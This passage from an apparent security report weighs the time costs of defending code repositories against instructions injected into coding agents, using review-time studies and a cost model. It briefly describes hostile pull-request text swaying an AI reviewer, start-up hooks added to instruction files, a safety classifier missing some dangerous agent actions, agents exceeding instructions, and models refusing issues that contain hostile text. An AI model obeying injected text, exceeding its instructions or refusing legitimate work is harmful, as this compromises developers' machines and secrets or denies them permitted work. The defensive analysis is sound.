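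Requiring approval for workflow runs is one of GitHub's stronger controls, because an outsider's pull request cannot start the agent until a maintainer approves the run. GitInject notes that this control offers no further protection after approval, so the maintainer should read the changes first, especially any to instruction files.

Projects have the least control over contributors' own computers. They can supply a container definition that leaves out passwords and restricts the network, but they cannot make anyone use it. A developer who opens a stranger's repository needs their own isolated environment, because the stranger also wrote the repository's container definition.

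## What the precautions cost in development speed

Building an isolated environment or removing an unneeded token from a workflow takes effort once. Other precautions take time repeatedly, because reviewers have to read each protected change while its author waits, and someone has to investigate false alarms and update pinned material. Agents with fewer permissions also do less work unattended, and if they keep stopping to ask for approval, people may learn to accept every request without reading it.

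Researchers have measured several of these delays for ordinary code review and software updates. Nobody seems to have measured how much time projects spend guarding against injected instructions, so any estimate has to start from that related research.

### Reviewers' time and authors' waiting

Open-source developers once reported spending an average of 6.4 hours a week on code review, while a study at Google found 3.2 hours, according to *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024). *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites advice to review no more than 200 lines of code an hour. At that rate, a 50-line change takes 15 minutes. Short changes take more time per line, because the reviewer has to stop other work and understand the context whatever the length. *DeputyDev* (2025), a report on an AI review tool, describes this overhead but gives no general figure for it. The overhead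 probably accounts for much of the time spent reviewing a two-line edit to AGENTS.md.

Developers usually wait much longer for a review than the review itself takes. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) cites median times from submission to acceptance of under 4 hours at Google and under 24 hours in eight large open-source projects. Some of the delay comes from merging rather than reviewing. *The Impact of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Code Review Process* (2025) cites a finding that accepted changes spend 29% to 63% of the review period waiting to be merged.

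The best evidence on code owners comes from *Automated Code Review Assignments* (2025), which covers 222 GitHub repositories in the year before and after each adopted a `CODEOWNERS` file. At adoption, merge times rose in 17.2% of the repositories, fell in 18.2%, and showed no statistically significant change in about 65%. Naming owners therefore does not seem to slow most projects down. However, the researchers did not check whether GitHub enforced the owners' approval. An owner reviewed, approved or merged only 19% of the pull requests in the full dataset, so requiring owners' approval could cause more delay than the study found.

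In the 139 repositories that named individual owners, those owners did 26% more review work per pull request after adoption. The total amount of human review per pull request barely changed, because other people did less of it.

The number of protected files greatly affects how much the precautions slow development. Most projects in the study protected either at most 10% of their files or at least 90%. In the first group, 11% of pull requests touched a protected file, compared with 93% in the second. A rule limited to agent configuration would normally affect few changes.

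### What happened when a company doubled its output

Any new review rule takes time from people who may already have too much to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use.

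| Measure | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The researchers estimate that a developer's own use of AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5, but they cannot tell how much of the remaining growth came from AI.

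The company's overall speed recovered because fewer changes received a written human review, not because reviewers read faster. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with such a review took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Reviewers approved about twice as many changes without comment as before, while the number they commented on stayed the same.

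The share of pull requests that undid earlier work did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weak evidence about security, because developers undo a change only after they notice a problem, and a malicious line in an instruction file may not break the software. The company also gave its staff unusually free access to AI, so other firms may see smaller increases.

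He and colleagues recommend that organisations decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. For repository hygiene, this would mean reserving some reviewers' time for agent configuration, even if automation handles most other changes. Otherwise, a code owner with a long queue may approve a hook without reading it, in which case the review rule delays the change without making the repository safer.

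Public projects may face similar pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in open-source AI repositories and found less human review as signs of automation increased. Pull requests with traces of AI were less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor.

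### Reviewing for quality and reviewing for injected instructions

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review is no longer worth the time it takes. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on it, and as AI reviewers improve, they leave fewer defects for people to find. Even if the argument is right about defects, it does not settle who should check agent configuration.

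Besides checking that code works and that colleagues can maintain it, a reviewer looking for injected instructions has to check who wrote the text, which agents will read it and what it could make them do. A pull request with a correct date fix can pass an ordinary code review but fail this one because it also adds a start-up hook. If the reviewer is an AI, the hostile text may also change its verdict, as it did in GitInject's test with a flawed security module. A team could reasonably let AI approve routine code while requiring a person to approve changes to CLAUDE.md.

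Automated review may save less time than teams hope. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews, found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty caused by a growing number of pull requests. The interviews suggest that people often turn to AI review because they already have too many pull requests.

Time spent on the two kinds of review should also be counted separately. If someone would have read a pull request anyway, checking it for injected instructions adds only the minutes spent on raw text, hidden characters and configuration changes, which none of these studies measured.

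### An illustrative cost model

A simple formula shows why it matters how many changes a rule covers:

weekly hours lost = *n*(*r* + *wb*)

Here *n* is the number of changes per week that need the extra approval, *r* is the reviewer's time per change in hours, *w* is the author's wait per change in hours, and *b* is the share of that wait the author spends idle. An author who can switch to another useful task has a low *b*.

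Suppose a review takes 15 minutes (*r* = 0.25), the author waits six hours (*w* = 6) and is idle for a fifth of that time (*b* = 0.2). These values are invented, though a six-hour wait falls between the medians for Google and the open-source projects. Each approval then takes 0.25 + 6 × 0.2 = 1.45 hours of the team's time. Requiring approval for five configuration changes a week takes 7.25 hours, while requiring it for all 200 of the team's changes takes 290.

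A team of 20 people would produce about 200 changes a week at the rate He and colleagues recorded in April 2026. If each person works 40 hours, the narrow rule takes up less than 1% of the team's time and the broad rule about 36%. The result depends heavily on *b*:

| Idle share of waiting (*b*) | Hours per change | 5 configuration changes | All 200 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 50 |
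| 0.05 | 0.55 | 2.75 | 110 |
| 0.2 | 1.45 | 7.25 | 290 |
| 0.5 | 3.25 | 16.25 | 650 |

Teams lose more working time to waiting than to reviewing once *b* exceeds about 4% (0.25 ÷ 6). At *b* = 0.2, halving the wait would save three hours a week on the five configuration changes, whereas halving the reading time would save less than 40 minutes. Teams should therefore have a second owner available when the first is away, rather than press owners to read faster. Developers can also put configuration changes in their own pull requests, so that a feature does not wait for approval of an unrelated hook.

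The model probably overestimates the slowdown for a team that already reviews everything, because it counts the whole review as extra when the rule may only change who does the reviewing. But it leaves out the time reviewers lose switching tasks, and it treats *w* as fixed, although a longer queue would increase it. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one reviewer and randomly arriving work, the average time to finish a review is proportional to 1/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of the reviewer's available time already in use. If *u* doubles from 45% to 90%, the average review takes 5.5 times as long to come back.

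The formula also omits the benefits. An owner may catch ordinary mistakes as well as attacks, and preventing the theft of one publishing token could be worth far more than 7.25 hours. The formula also doesn't count the harm from delaying an urgent fix or losing contributors who give up.

### False alarms and updates to pinned material

None of these sources gives the time a maintainer needs to dismiss a false alarm about hidden text. The total time may be modest for a single project. If a popular project gets 20 false alarms a year and each takes 15 minutes, it would lose five hours a year.

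Alarms slow development much less when software can handle them. Anthropic tested the classifier behind auto mode on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and reports that a fast first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second check, applied only to flagged actions, reduced this to 0.4%. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries another approach, and it asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. However, adding the second check also let more dangerous actions through. The two checks together missed 17% of a set of 52 dangerous actions, compared with 6.6% for the first check alone. Those 52 were cases of agents exceeding their instructions, so the figure may not apply to attacks.

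The best measurements of pinning concern software packages. In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) simulated a year of updates for projects that use npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. They compared each project's actual version rules with a scenario in which every direct dependency was pinned and nobody updated the pins. Pinning raised the average number of outdated direct dependencies from 5.96 to 8.78, and the number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities from 2.13 to 2.70. Keeping the pins current avoids much of this risk but takes work.

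Pinning also gave weaker protection than many developers expect, because a pinned package may still allow new versions of its own dependencies. In projects with at least 498 direct and indirect dependencies, pinning only the direct ones slightly increased the number of places where a malicious update could enter. Unlike a stored documentation page, a plugin's scripts may have indirect dependencies too.

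Update bots reduce the work. Dependabot, GitHub's own bot, opens a pull request when a new version appears, and *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) found it in 69.2% of the workflow histories it examined. In a study of Java projects, *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), Dependabot's routine version updates were associated with the shortest delays, but few projects used them. Most of the delay occurred before anyone opened a pull request or issue about the update, which suggests that starting an update is a bigger obstacle than reviewing it. Maintainers may have to write their own script to check for new versions of a guide stored as plain text.

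Some projects deliberately delay updates so that other people have time to discover a malicious release. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories had adopted Dependabot's cooldown setting within its first ten months, most commonly with a seven-day delay. According to *YUL* (2026), the drawback is that projects run outdated versions for longer, including versions with known flaws. No comparable study measures the time needed to keep pinned documentation up to date.

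### Approval prompts and lost automation

Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for the way people stop paying attention to requests when there are too many. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, but that alone is weak evidence of fatigue because most requests are harmless. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence. The company reports that they blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Developers on real projects may do better, because the testers had none of their own work at stake and Anthropic was making a case for the automated alternative.

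Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, often broad enough to permit nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links such habits to harm. Of 290 reports of agents harming users' files, 80 involved automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information, such as a request to run a setup script with no description of what it would do.

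Developers who review code carefully are not much better at checking the actions their agents ask to take. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions carelessly than those who did not (70% against 43%), even after adjusting for how much they used agents. The survey relied on volunteers' own accounts and cannot establish causes, but it suggests that warning people about attacks will not be enough to make them read approval prompts.

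A better approach is to ask for permission less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that automatically allowing actions inside a sandbox reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. This works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly, but that person makes a single decision carefully instead of rushing through many approvals.

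Frequent prompts also make an agent less useful. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that with the original default settings, a developer could not start a large task and walk away. Anthropic says that auto mode users among its team and enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests. Developers who already produced more may have been quicker to adopt it, so the figure does not show how much work the prompts had prevented. The additional pull requests also need review, which can move the delay to that stage.

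There is less evidence on how much restricting automated workflows slows development, because GitInject's tests included only five ordinary reviews. Models can also cause delays by refusing to process an issue that contains hostile text.

### Whether fewer instruction files would help

A project could reduce both its exposure and its review work by keeping less text in its instruction files, if its agents do not need that text. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, researchers at ETH Zurich and LogicStar.ai tested whether agents need it.

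The study used 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written instruction files, and 300 tasks from popular Python projects that had none. Four combinations of agent and model attempted each task once without an instruction file and once with an AI-generated one. They also attempted the 138 tasks once with the developers' own files. Automated tests then checked the resulting code.

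| Instruction file | Change in success rate | Change in cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, popular projects | −0.5% | +20% |
| Generated, lesser-known projects | −2% | +23% |
| Written by developers, lesser-known projects | +2.4% | up to +19% |

None of the changes in success rate was statistically significant. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones, so careful writing may make some difference. Agents took two to four more steps per task with a file than without one. They followed the file's advice closely, using uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise.

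The researchers recommend leaving out generated files and including only what agents cannot learn from the README, such as unusual conventions. They tested on Python, which models know well, and used models that have since been replaced. Other results are more favourable to instruction files. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a study in which instruction files made Codex-family agents more efficient, and Vercel's agents did best with an index of new documentation in AGENTS.md. Both sets of findings are consistent with using a short file that contains only information the model lacks.

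A short file gives reviewers less to read and is less likely to go out of date. The files in the ETH Zurich tests averaged 641 words, and the longest had about 2,000. Even deleting the file would not end the risk, because an outsider can add a new one in a pull request. The code-owner rule should therefore also cover instruction files that do not exist yet.

### Costs and benefits for three kinds of project

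| Practice | What it protects | Solo developer | Company team | Public project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner approval for agent configuration | Everyone who works in a copy of the project | Adds little, as there is no second person | A few short waits a week | A few reviews a week, mostly by core maintainers |
| Removing hidden text before agents read it | Agents that read issues and pull requests | Unnecessary without such an agent | Cheap, unless agents coordinate through hidden text | Some set-up, with exceptions for the project's own markers |
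| Pinning plugins and documentation | Agents that use outside material | The developer must read every update | One review can serve the whole team | One review can serve all contributors who use the pinned copy |
| Limiting workflow permissions | The project's secrets and releases | One-time work, if there are any workflows | One-time work, plus checks when agents change | One-time work, but outsiders may lose some automated help |
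| Isolated environments | The developer's computer and passwords | Some set-up and maintenance | One shared design for everyone | Maintainers cannot make contributors use one |

For a solo developer, isolation is probably the best use of time, because it limits the harm from unfamiliar repositories and makes most approval prompts unnecessary. A solo developer has nobody else to wait for, so reviewing a change or an update takes only as long as reading it. The developer can keep that time short by installing few plugins and deleting instructions that agents do not need. Written security rules take even less time, but Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that they cannot replace isolation.

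In a company team, one engineer can build a container or review a plugin for everyone, and a narrow code-owner rule takes little of the team's time even under the model's less favourable assumptions. The greater danger is that the company adds the rule while doubling the number of changes its reviewers must handle. The company should give the owners of agent configuration time for these reviews and occasionally check whether they are reading what they approve.

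A public project with many outside contributors should start with the workflows that strangers can trigger. Limiting a triage agent's permissions doesn't slow contributors down if the agent only labels issues. Requiring a maintainer to approve each outsider's workflow run causes more delay, because contributors must wait for a volunteer to read their changes. They can usually do something else while they wait, so the delay may take up almost none of their working time, but some will lose interest and not come back. A project can reduce the wait by running ordinary tests automatically, without secrets, and requiring approval only for jobs that start an agent or have access to a credential.
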